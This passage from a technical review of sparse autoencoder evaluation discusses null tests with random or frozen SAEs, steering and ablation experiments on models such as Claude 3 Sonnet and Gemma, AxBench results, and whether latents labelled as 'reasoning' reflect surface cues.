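The method takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same SAE. Across 48 SAEs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's automated-interpretability scores, and it put 77% of pairs of SAEs in the same order. But Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best match on the same 48 SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. SAEs with a low L0 tend to get better interpretability scores, so part of the agreement comes from L0 rather than from the stories. Gulko and colleagues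 also left Matryoshka SAEs, for which they had no SAEBench scores, out of the comparison of designs.

Each part of the score depends on the single most responsive latent for a given pair, so we learn little about the thousands of others. The two stories also differ in many ways, including mood, setting and vocabulary, so a latent for dusty rooms could produce a high contrast score for "computer". CE-Bench therefore doesn't establish that any latent is legible or detects a particular concept. Gulko and colleagues suggest using it as a quick filter while developing SAEs and reporting other measures for the final evaluation. That seems about right, because the score they tuned it to match is hardly affected by low recall.

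## Comparing trained latents with random ones

Some tests, such as automated interpretability and RAVEL, can't use planted features. Another way to check them is a null test, in which researchers make part of the system random, so that its latents cannot have captured learned concepts in the usual way, and then score those latents. If high scores reliably indicate learned concepts, these latents should score much lower than an ordinary SAE's.

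The reasoning is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds after a high score = odds before × P(high score | learned concept) ÷ P(high score | null)

Suppose 90% of the latents that capture a learned concept score above 0.8. If only 10% of the null latents do, a score above 0.8 multiplies the odds that a latent captures a learned concept by nine. If 80% of the null latents do, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.1, so a high score is very weak evidence of a learned concept.

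Researchers have made three different things random:

| Null | Language model | SAE | A high score would mean that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained SAE | Trained | Random weights | The SAE doesn't need training |
| Partly frozen SAE | Trained | Trained, except for one random part | That part doesn't need to be learned |
| Random language model | Random weights | Trained | The model doesn't need to have learned anything |

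### An SAE that nobody trained

Interpretability scores pass the easiest of these tests. Paulo and colleagues included an untrained TopK SAE in their comparisons and got these median scores:

| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Trained SAE | 0.76 | 0.74 |

On fuzzing, three quarters of the untrained SAE's latents scored 0.60 or less, while three quarters of the trained SAE's latents scored 0.67 or more. Chanin's SAE with random weights also scored poorly on SAEBench's interpretability test, just below the test's 71% floor.

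Paulo and colleagues also scored latents by their effects. They changed a latent's activation while Gemma 2 9B was generating text, had a model explain how the output changed, and measured how much the altered text raised the probability a scorer assigned to that explanation. Trained latents scored higher than random ones, especially when the change was large.

The results are less clear for images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by looking at the images that activated their latents. Some trained latents showed clearer concepts than the random ones in two of the four layers they examined, but many trained latents in the other two layers were also ambiguous.

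An untrained SAE is a weak baseline. Outperforming it shows that training an SAE makes its latents easier to interpret, but the SAE might have learned regularities in the text rather than concepts the model learned.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test in *Sanity Checks*. They trained SAEs in the normal way, except that they held one part at or near its random starting values:

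- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only when each latent fires and how strongly.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder rows stay random. The SAE learns the thresholds for firing and the decoder directions.

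They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, and SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of web text for each SAE. The next table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160, averaged over three random starts.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
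| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Another test measured the interpretability of 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o mini described each latent from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to separate 50 activating texts from 50 random ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

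According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72), but the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline did well on everything. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.13 below the trained SAEs on probing with five latents, and the frozen decoder scored 0.17 below them on RAVEL.

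The RAVEL gap is larger than it looks, because a mask that swaps nothing scores about 0.5, and the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely above that. In layer 19 and in Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and most baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. The near-tie in those cases is weak evidence about the baselines, because no SAE did well enough for the test to separate them.

Interpretability tests and sparse probing don't depend on the decoder directions, as Chanin showed by shuffling the decoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when each latent should fire, which is what these tests measure. The proper null for them is therefore an SAE with a frozen encoder, and it did clearly worse. Its probing accuracy was 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got in the same layer from single entries of the activation vector, without an SAE. Still, a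 fully trained SAE scored only 0.08 higher than the one with the frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the number of latents inflates probing scores, because among tens of thousands, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

Across all layers and both of the main designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than SAEs with a random part in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. If there were no real differences, only one or two in each 30 would be expected to be significant, so "match" is too strong a word for these results. With only three random starts, some of the other comparisons may have missed a real difference. However, many of the gaps are small, which is more worrying because an SAE with a random part should have been far behind.

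### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder produced the closest results, so the argument depends heavily on how random that decoder is. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1 ÷ √2,304, or 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align with a feature about 30 times as closely as a random direction typically does.

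Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table also includes the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, and a column for the closest alignment each limit permits.

| Minimum cosine with start | Closest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
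| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The probing and RAVEL scores hardly change between 0.80 and 0.95, which Korznikov and colleagues take as a sign that the tests are insensitive to the directions. The last row suggests another explanation, at least for RAVEL. The score drops to 0.56 when the directions can't move at all, so most of what RAVEL measures seems to come from the small movements. Explained variance also drops sharply at that point.

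The paper describes this as possible *lazy training*, in which a network lowers its loss by making small adjustments to its random starting values. One ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training steps, when most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. Its final explained variance was 0.86.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the soft-frozen latents' 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. These latents therefore almost certainly don't match the model's features in the strict sense, yet they do as well on RAVEL as fully trained latents and nearly as well on interpretability. So neither score can establish that latents have recovered the model's features. But the result doesn't show that random directions are enough, because the soft-frozen directions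 were partly learned.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Researchers can also train an ordinary SAE on a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, so the emphasis has moved from the SAEs to the scores. They compared the trained models with four alternatives:

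- **Step 0** has the weights that Pythia had before any training.
- **Re-randomised including embeddings** has random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
- **Re-randomised excluding embeddings** is similar but keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network, and the matching output weights.
- **Control** has all the trained weights but receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so nothing in the input identifies the token.

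The SAEs used the TopK design, with 64 times as many latents as the activation vector had dimensions and an L0 of 32. Heap and colleagues randomly sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing, using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge. They report the scores as AUROCs.

In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomised models overlap, while the control is close to chance. The paper shows these averages only in graphs, but it lists scores for some randomly chosen latents. Sixteen from the trained model average an AUROC of 0.85, and four from early layers of the control average 0.51. Reconstruction quality is also much closer between the trained and randomised models than between either and the control. Loss recovered can't be compared this way, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

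The similarity was weaker in small models. In Pythia-70M, latents from the randomised versions had relatively low scores. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated parts of the experiment with a billion training tokens instead of 100 million, and with other widths and L0 values.

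### Telling token latents from abstract ones

The examples suggest fairly clearly that the latents of a random transformer detect particular tokens. One in layer 20 fires on the token "Stark", whether it appears in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" or the name of a lighting company. Another fires on "Pul" in "Pulitzer" and "Pulverizer". A random network produces roughly similar activations each time it processes the same token, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token. A judge can easily interpret such a latent because the same token is marked in every text.

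Heap and colleagues wanted a measure that would separate these latents from more abstract ones. For each latent, they took its strongest examples and calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. If a latent fires only on "Stark", that token's share is 1 and H is 0. If its activation is spread evenly over eight different tokens, H is log 8.

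In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. For the sixteen latents from Pythia-6.9B, it averaged 0.09 in layers 0 to 8 and 0.47 in layers 12 to 28, on the paper's scale. In the randomised models, entropy generally stayed low. The control had high entropy throughout, because its latents could not correspond to particular tokens.

High entropy suggests a concept only when the latent also has a good interpretability score. In the randomised models, latents that fired on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained model had latents that combined high entropy with a high score. One such latent, in layer 16, fires on various numbers, mostly house numbers in European addresses, and has an AUROC of 0.96.

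The entropy of the tokens a latent fires on is a useful diagnostic, but Heap and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure abstractness directly. A latent for the word "not" could matter a great deal to the model yet have an entropy near zero. One that fires on every spelling of "colour" would have a higher entropy without being much more abstract.

### Why random networks produce legible latents

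Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. The text itself may have a sparse structure that random networks preserve, or random networks may add such structure. A short calculation supports preservation. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz plus noise, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The strengths z are the same and still mostly zero. Only the directions change, from D to WD, so an SAE could be used to look for the same sparse structure in the output.

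Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network that included one. Before the data went through the network, SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct data made of sparse features than to reconstruct structureless noise. Afterward, the difference was much smaller, and the noise had become easier to reconstruct sparsely. This suggests that random networks add some sparsity of their own. However, the experiment measured superposition by how well SAEs reconstructed the data at a given sparsity, and the tests with planted features showed that this measure is unreliable. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more.

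The control suggests that the high scores come from the text. It kept every trained weight, but its scores fell to chance once the input no longer identified the tokens, whereas random weights with identifiable tokens gave high scores. A trained network can't do what it learned to do when its input is meaningless, so the control doesn't cleanly separate the effects of training and text. The results do show that consistent token identity is enough to produce many legible latents.

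Results from board games suggest how to design a test that random models fail. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because most words occur rarely but useful chess concepts need not. Another likely reason is that the chess concepts require computation. A random network can pass on the word "Stark", but a network has to keep track of the moves to represent a knight on F3.

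### What follows when random latents score well

These results could mean that SAE latents aren't real concepts, that the scores are a weak test, or that text is so structured that almost any sparse method finds interpretable patterns in it.

A score that can't distinguish trained latents from random ones is little evidence for or against the trained latents being real. The frozen SAEs are also applied to the activations of trained models, so an interpretable latent in one of them might respond to something the model learned, even if its direction is inaccurate. The "Stark" latent has no connection to learning, but it isn't an error, because the random network's activations do carry the token's identity. Heap and colleagues note that SAEs might be accurately capturing the simple computation a random network performs.

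Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture information from trained transformers that random ones don't contain. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs. However, their overview of SAE limitations lists the Heap result as a case of "spurious features", a harsher reading than Heap and colleagues give it.

The scores are reasonable measures of whether a latent's firing pattern can be described, since mismatched explanations, untrained SAEs and scrambled inputs all score near chance. But they fail as evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. If an SAE averages 0.85 on fuzzing, we can conclude that many of its latents have describable firing patterns, but an SAE trained on a model of the same size with random weights might have scored about as well. This is partly because text itself has structure,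 which latents can reflect even when the model has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues used only one family of models, one type of training text and one explainer. Korznikov and colleagues tested only two language models and ran the interpretability comparison once per SAE. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three frozen baselines on the same data, repeat the runs where possible and report the gap for each test separately. This makes evaluation take several times as much computation, since each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 processor, but it would make a high score much easier to interpret. For interpretability and probing, the frozen encoder is the baseline worth training first.

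### Random latents as a control for patching

A null can also help to judge one latent at a time. In patching, an experimenter replaces a latent's value with another and measures how much the output changes. Changing almost any latent will move the output a little, so the size of the effect means little without a comparison. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares it with the effect of patching other latents chosen at random:

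relative effect = average change from the concept's latents ÷ average change from random latents

The study used a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of price swings inferred from option prices, for a fund tracking the S&P 500. The candidate concepts were financial quantities specified in advance, so nobody had to guess what the latents might represent.

In the usual checks, five families of concepts appeared consistently across random starts, and probes on the latents explained 27% to 49% of the variation in four quantities in new data. Only moneyness, which describes how an option's agreed price compares with the current market price, also passed the comparison with random latents. Patching its latents changed the forecast 4.49 times as much as patching random ones, while the average effect for every other family was no larger than the random one. Patching a pair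 of latents, for moneyness and an earlier measure of skew, also had a larger effect than expected from 300 random pairs (p = 0.030), but this is much weaker evidence.

These random latents come from the same trained SAE, so some of them may represent things the network relies on, which makes them a stricter baseline than untrained latents. A concept whose latents do no better than this average could still affect the forecast. The result also comes from a small forecasting network rather than a language model. Even so, the study gives a concrete case in which an SAE's latents carry information about a quantity, but changing them affects the forecast no more than changing random latents does.

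## Testing whether the model uses what a latent detects

The usual way to find out whether a model uses a latent is to change the latent's value while the model runs and see what happens to the output, as the volatility study did.

### Ablation, steering and patching

The three common interventions all replace a latent's value f with another value v. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the steps:

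1. Encode the activation vector x with the SAE, decode it again to get x̂, and keep the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
2. Replace f with v and leave the other latents alone.
3. Decode the new list of values, add e, and pass the result to the rest of the model.

Adding e keeps the SAE's own errors from affecting the output. All that remains is a change along the latent's decoder direction w:

x′ = x + (v − f)w

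In ablation, v is zero. In patching, v is the latent's value on some other text. In steering, the experimenter chooses v, often several times the latent's highest value on ordinary text. Some researchers steer by adding a fixed multiple of w instead, which is equivalent wherever the latent is inactive.

For example, suppose a latent fires on errors in code, and the model is reading a programming session in which the next line will be either an error message or normal output. After a line with a bug, the log-odds of an error message are 2. After the correct version of the line, they are −4. The latent's value is 6 on the bug and 0 on the correct line, its maximum on any text is 10, and each unit adds 0.2 to the log-odds. These numbers are invented, but they show how differently the three interventions can turn out:

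| Intervention | Code | Latent's value | Log-odds | Probability of an error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bug | 6 | 2 | 88% |
| Ablation | Bug | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |
| None | Correct | 0 | −4 | 2% |
| Patching from the bug | Correct | 6 | −2.8 | 6% |
| Steering at 3 × maximum | Correct | 30 | 2 | 88% |

Steering with the latent makes the model as confident of an error as a real bug does. But when there is a real bug, the latent accounts for only 1.2 of the 6-point rise in the log-odds of an error, so the model gets most of its information about the bug from sources other than this latent.

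### What an intervention can establish

It is easiest to show that changing the latent changes the output, but this means little without a comparison to random latents. A change that also fits the latent's description is more informative, for example if the model predicts an error message rather than unrelated text.

Even then, the model might not rely on the latent in normal operation. To test this, the experimenter has to change the latent on texts where it is already active, keep its value within the normal range, and check whether the model gets worse at something the latent should help with. Ablation and patching can meet these conditions, but strong steering usually can't.

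One reason is that decoder directions overlap. Suppose the latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a feature that the model does use. Steering with a value of 30 adds 9 units of that feature, which may be more than any real text would produce. The output then changes in a sensible way because of the other feature. Another reason is that transformers usually rescale the activation vector x before each layer uses it. If steering adds a perpendicular vector three times as long as x, rescaling shrinks everything x contained to about a third of its usual size (1 ÷ √10), so the model loses much of its other information about the text.

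Ablation can also mislead. If two latents carry the same information, removing only one may have no effect, even though removing both would make the model fail. If a latent's direction includes a second feature, ablating the latent removes that feature too. This is why removing the latent for "short" hurt Gemma's ability to name the letter S, which nobody could have predicted from the description "the word 'short'".

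### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known steering results come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. One latent fired on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. When they held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Holding a latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

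The study of a latent for errors in code was more thorough. The latent fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. Given correct code, the model made up an error message when the latent was set to three times its maximum activation. Given faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug when the latent was set to minus five times its maximum. If the faulty prompt also ended with a marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function correctly, although this depended on the details of the prompt.

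A third example was a latent for functions that add numbers. It fired on the name of a function that performed addition, even if the function did so only by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues held the latent at five times its maximum activation while the model predicted what a function that multiplies 1 by 2 would print. The model answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

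Templeton and colleagues call the steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the latents. The results are good evidence that the effects of steering fit the interpretations. The researchers had interpreted the latents only from the texts that activated them, and then steered the bridge and transport latents in contexts where they were inactive, so the effects could have failed to match. But because those latents were inactive, the experiments don't test what they do in texts that activate them. The error latent was also set to a negative value, which a ReLU latent can never take. Setting it to zero on faulty code would have better tested whether the model relies on it.

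For the addition latent, there is some evidence of reliance as well. Templeton and colleagues calculated attributions, which estimate each latent's contribution to an output without ablating the latents one by one. A common version is

attribution = f × (change in the output per unit of f)

In the earlier example, the error latent's attribution on the bug would be 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. The addition latent was among the ten with the strongest attributions when the model had to execute code containing an addition function. Attribution is estimated on a text where the latent matters at its normal value, so it is more direct evidence of reliance than the steering is. But it is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong if the output doesn't change in proportion to f.

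Templeton and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to interpret, and acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether latents faithfully capture the model's computations. The examples show that some latents in a large model have effects that fit their descriptions, but they don't show how common such latents are.

### Removing a group of latents

A model is likely to spread a task over several latents, so researchers also look for *circuits*, groups of latents that together carry out a computation. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested such groups in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used four tasks in which the prompt shows the model what to do:

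- **Copying:** find an earlier occurrence of a random sequence of words and repeat the word that followed it.
- **Labelling:** learn from the prompt which words go with which label, then give the label for a new list.
- **Rule completion:** complete rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- **Translation:** translate a word after seeing a few examples.

For each task, they picked out the latents that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of examples. They ablated all of these at once and put the SAE's reconstruction error back in. As a control, they ablated equally large groups of other latents with similar firing rates and strengths, 20 times per task. The results for a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents were as follows:

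| Task | Latents ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Average accuracy with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Labelling | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Rule completion | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The model originally answered all these examples correctly, so the drops are measured from 100%. They were similar or larger in a Matryoshka SAE and smaller in a ReLU SAE, where accuracy on copying was 95.7% after removing the chosen latents and 98.3% after removing the controls. But in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the chosen latents lowered accuracy more than removing the controls.

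This is much better evidence of reliance than steering provides. The latents were active, the intervention only removed them, and the controls accounted for the general damage that any ablation does. However, the result applies to each group as a whole, and Hoang and colleagues point out that some latents in a group may be unnecessary. They also chose latents by how consistently they fired rather than by what they seemed to mean, and a latent that fires in nearly every example might stand for something as general as "the answer comes next". A full account of a circuit would also have to explain how latents in one layer affect those in later layers, which removing a group from a single layer can't show.

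RAVEL, the test that swaps facts about cities, gives even weaker evidence about single latents, because its groups are far larger. In the same ReLU SAE, the mask for changing a city's country selected 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the total.

### What activates a latent and what it promotes

The encoder determines which texts activate a latent, while the latent's effect on the output depends on the decoder direction and the later layers. The SAE's training loss does not require this effect to correspond to what the latent detects. A latent that fires on opening brackets might raise the probability of a closing bracket, or of a number, or have no consistent effect.

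A person can describe a latent by what activates it or by what it promotes. Input-side descriptions come from texts on which the latent fires. To get an output-side description, one can change the latent and see which tokens become more or less likely. Explanation and detection scores test only the input side.

Hoang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish two kinds of latent. *Input features* mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, while *output features* have an understandable effect on the text it writes. Steering a model requires output features, but choosing latents by how clear their activating texts are may select input features instead.

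Hoang and colleagues found a further complication, which is that a latent's effect often changes with the context. They ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the score for every possible next token changed. They then measured how alike these changes were:

consistency = average cosine similarity between the changes in two different contexts

A value of 1 means that the latent pushes the output in the same direction every time. The value should be much lower for the copying task, because a latent that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another should raise the score of a different word each time, even though it is doing the same job.

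Very few latents passed the test for a single consistent direction. In the four prompt-based tasks, only three of 239 cases did, counting a latent once for each task it appeared in. Of the 10,632 latents involved in facts about countries that had enough data, only 25 passed, even though those facts don't depend on the prompt. Another 14% to 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied mostly along a few directions or showed a weaker pattern of that kind. So even if a latent stands for France, removing it might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and affect the grammar in another.

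These figures probably understate how many latents have a consistent effect that matters. Hoang and colleagues compared only the directions of the changes, so a latent with a tiny, erratic effect counts as much as one with a large one. Many latents also fit no defined category, and the experiment covered one layer of one small model. Still, a short list of promoted tokens probably doesn't adequately describe most latents.

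### Comparing latents with simpler ways to steer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether typical latents can steer a model towards the concepts they supposedly represent. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and steered the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B while the models followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read as fluent text (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

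score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a response that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge would score 0 if the user had asked for a recipe. For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths, then measured the score on five others.

They also tested how well each method detected the concept in labelled text. The table gives the average detection score as an AUROC and the average steering score out of 2.

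| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means takes the average activation vector of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1 learns one direction from labelled examples and trains it jointly for detection and steering.

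The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for a response rated 1 in all three respects. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most one steered response in six was minimally acceptable in all three. The form of the intervention can't fully explain the low average, since ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction and scored over three times as high.

The published descriptions were part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score did not improve. The gap between detection and steering was wider for linear probes, which had nearly the best detection scores and some of the worst steering scores. Whether or not it comes from an SAE, a direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it often differs from the one that makes the model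 write about the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They labelled latents of Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they calculated an F1 score, adjusted for how common the tag was. They then dropped latents with little effect on the output, using a measure from Arad and colleagues, and kept the 50 best matches. These latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. When they skipped the filter for output effects, the effects of the latents they kept still matched the labels surprisingly often.

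AxBench tested a sample of described latents and found that most steer poorly, while Jørgensen and Hansen picked the most promising latents from a large set and found that these steer well. Both findings can be true, and together they suggest that before using a latent for steering, it is worth checking both that its label is accurate and that it strongly affects the output. Jørgensen and Hansen also present choosing a separate steering strength for each latent as an improvement on AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose strengths separately for each concept in AxBench.

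Neither result shows whether the model relies on a latent. A latent might be essential for understanding a question about baseball but unable to make the model bring up baseball unprompted. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that prompting has an unfair advantage as a baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

### Whether legible latents steer better

Wang and colleagues compared the SAEBench interpretability scores of their 90 SAEs with AxBench steering scores. The SAEs came from three language models, five designs and six levels of L0. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation:

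τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in opposite order

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means that in about 65% of SAE pairs, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of this agreement may come from L0, since sparser SAEs tend to have higher interpretability scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with about the same L0, the average correlation was 0.165, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was clearest at an L0 of about 50, where it was 0.54. At an L0 of 520 it was −0.22, although that could easily be chance. These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable latents within an SAE steer better.

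Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that steer well, without using descriptions. They amplified each latent and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Choosing latents that caused large changes raised the average steering score from 0.149 to 0.339, compared with 0.260 using Arad and colleagues' measure. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over that measure, but the improvement in mean scores is only about 30%. They also tested several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which would inflate the gain somewhat. Even so, it makes sense that a direct measure of a latent's effect on the output predicts steering better than a measure of what activates it.

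After this selection, interpretability had a correlation of −0.069 with each SAE's percentage *gain* in steering score, not with its final score. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that interpretability doesn't matter for the most useful latents. But an SAE that starts out steering badly has more room for a large percentage gain, so interpretable latents could still steer better.

### Latents labelled as "reasoning"

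Steering can also seem to confirm a wrong description. Several studies have found latents that fire more on written-out reasoning than on other text, and have reported that steering them makes a model reason at greater length. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that a latent for the word "wait" could produce both results. The word is common in reasoning text, and a model that writes "wait" more often will tend to produce longer answers in that style.

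Ma and colleagues tested the idea on six language models. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the words or phrases that most activated each latent, and measured how many standard deviations its activation rose. Across the 22 combinations, 45% to 90% of the latents rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations. That is a low threshold, and they counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. At a threshold of 0.8, conventionally considered a large effect, 23% to 66% of the latents qualified in the 14 combinations from their three main models.

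Next they examined 248 latents that had not responded to inserted words. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each latent detected and to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that raised the latent's activation above half its maximum on the reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but brought the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

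A latent with fairly high but imperfect precision and recall could fail this test, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and could stop after finding three of each kind. Running the same search on latents for a simpler concept, such as Arabic script, would help show how often good latents fail. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by differences in activation, and allow that information about reasoning might be spread over many latents.

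They suggest a reason why SAEs would favour such surface cues. Suppose reasoning text always adds a vector of length 1 along one "wait" direction, and another vector of typical length 1 that represents the reasoning itself. The second vector varies from text to text and is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, so its typical size along each is only 0.1. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, the best value for a latent along any of these directions is

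latent value = size along its direction − λ/2, or zero if that is negative

The latent for "wait" has a value of 0.8. A latent for any other direction is active only if the size along that direction exceeds 0.2, which happens about 5% of the time. The SAE keeps only about 1% of the second vector's squared length, even though it has a correct latent for every direction. The example assumes that reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, which nobody has established for real models.

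Finally, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidate latents, adding each latent's direction at twice its maximum activation. They describe the effects as minimal changes or drops in accuracy, but two of the drops were large. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one latent and to 20.2% with another. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so steering probably stopped the model from giving usable answers. That could have happened whether the latents represented reasoning or the word "wait".

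## Whether retraining finds the same latents

Scoring a latent or steering with it involves only one trained SAE. But an SAE starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the random seed, and changing the seed produces a different SAE. The language model and its features stay the same. So if SAEs recovered the model's features, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn the same latents in a different order. A latent that appears in only one run would need some other explanation.

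### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so researchers first have to match the latents of one SAE to those of the other. They usually pair them one to one so that the total cosine similarity between their decoder directions is as high as possible. The MCC uses the same method to match an SAE's latents to planted features.

Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, with these cosine similarities:

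| | Latent P | Latent Q | Latent R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Latent 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Latent 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

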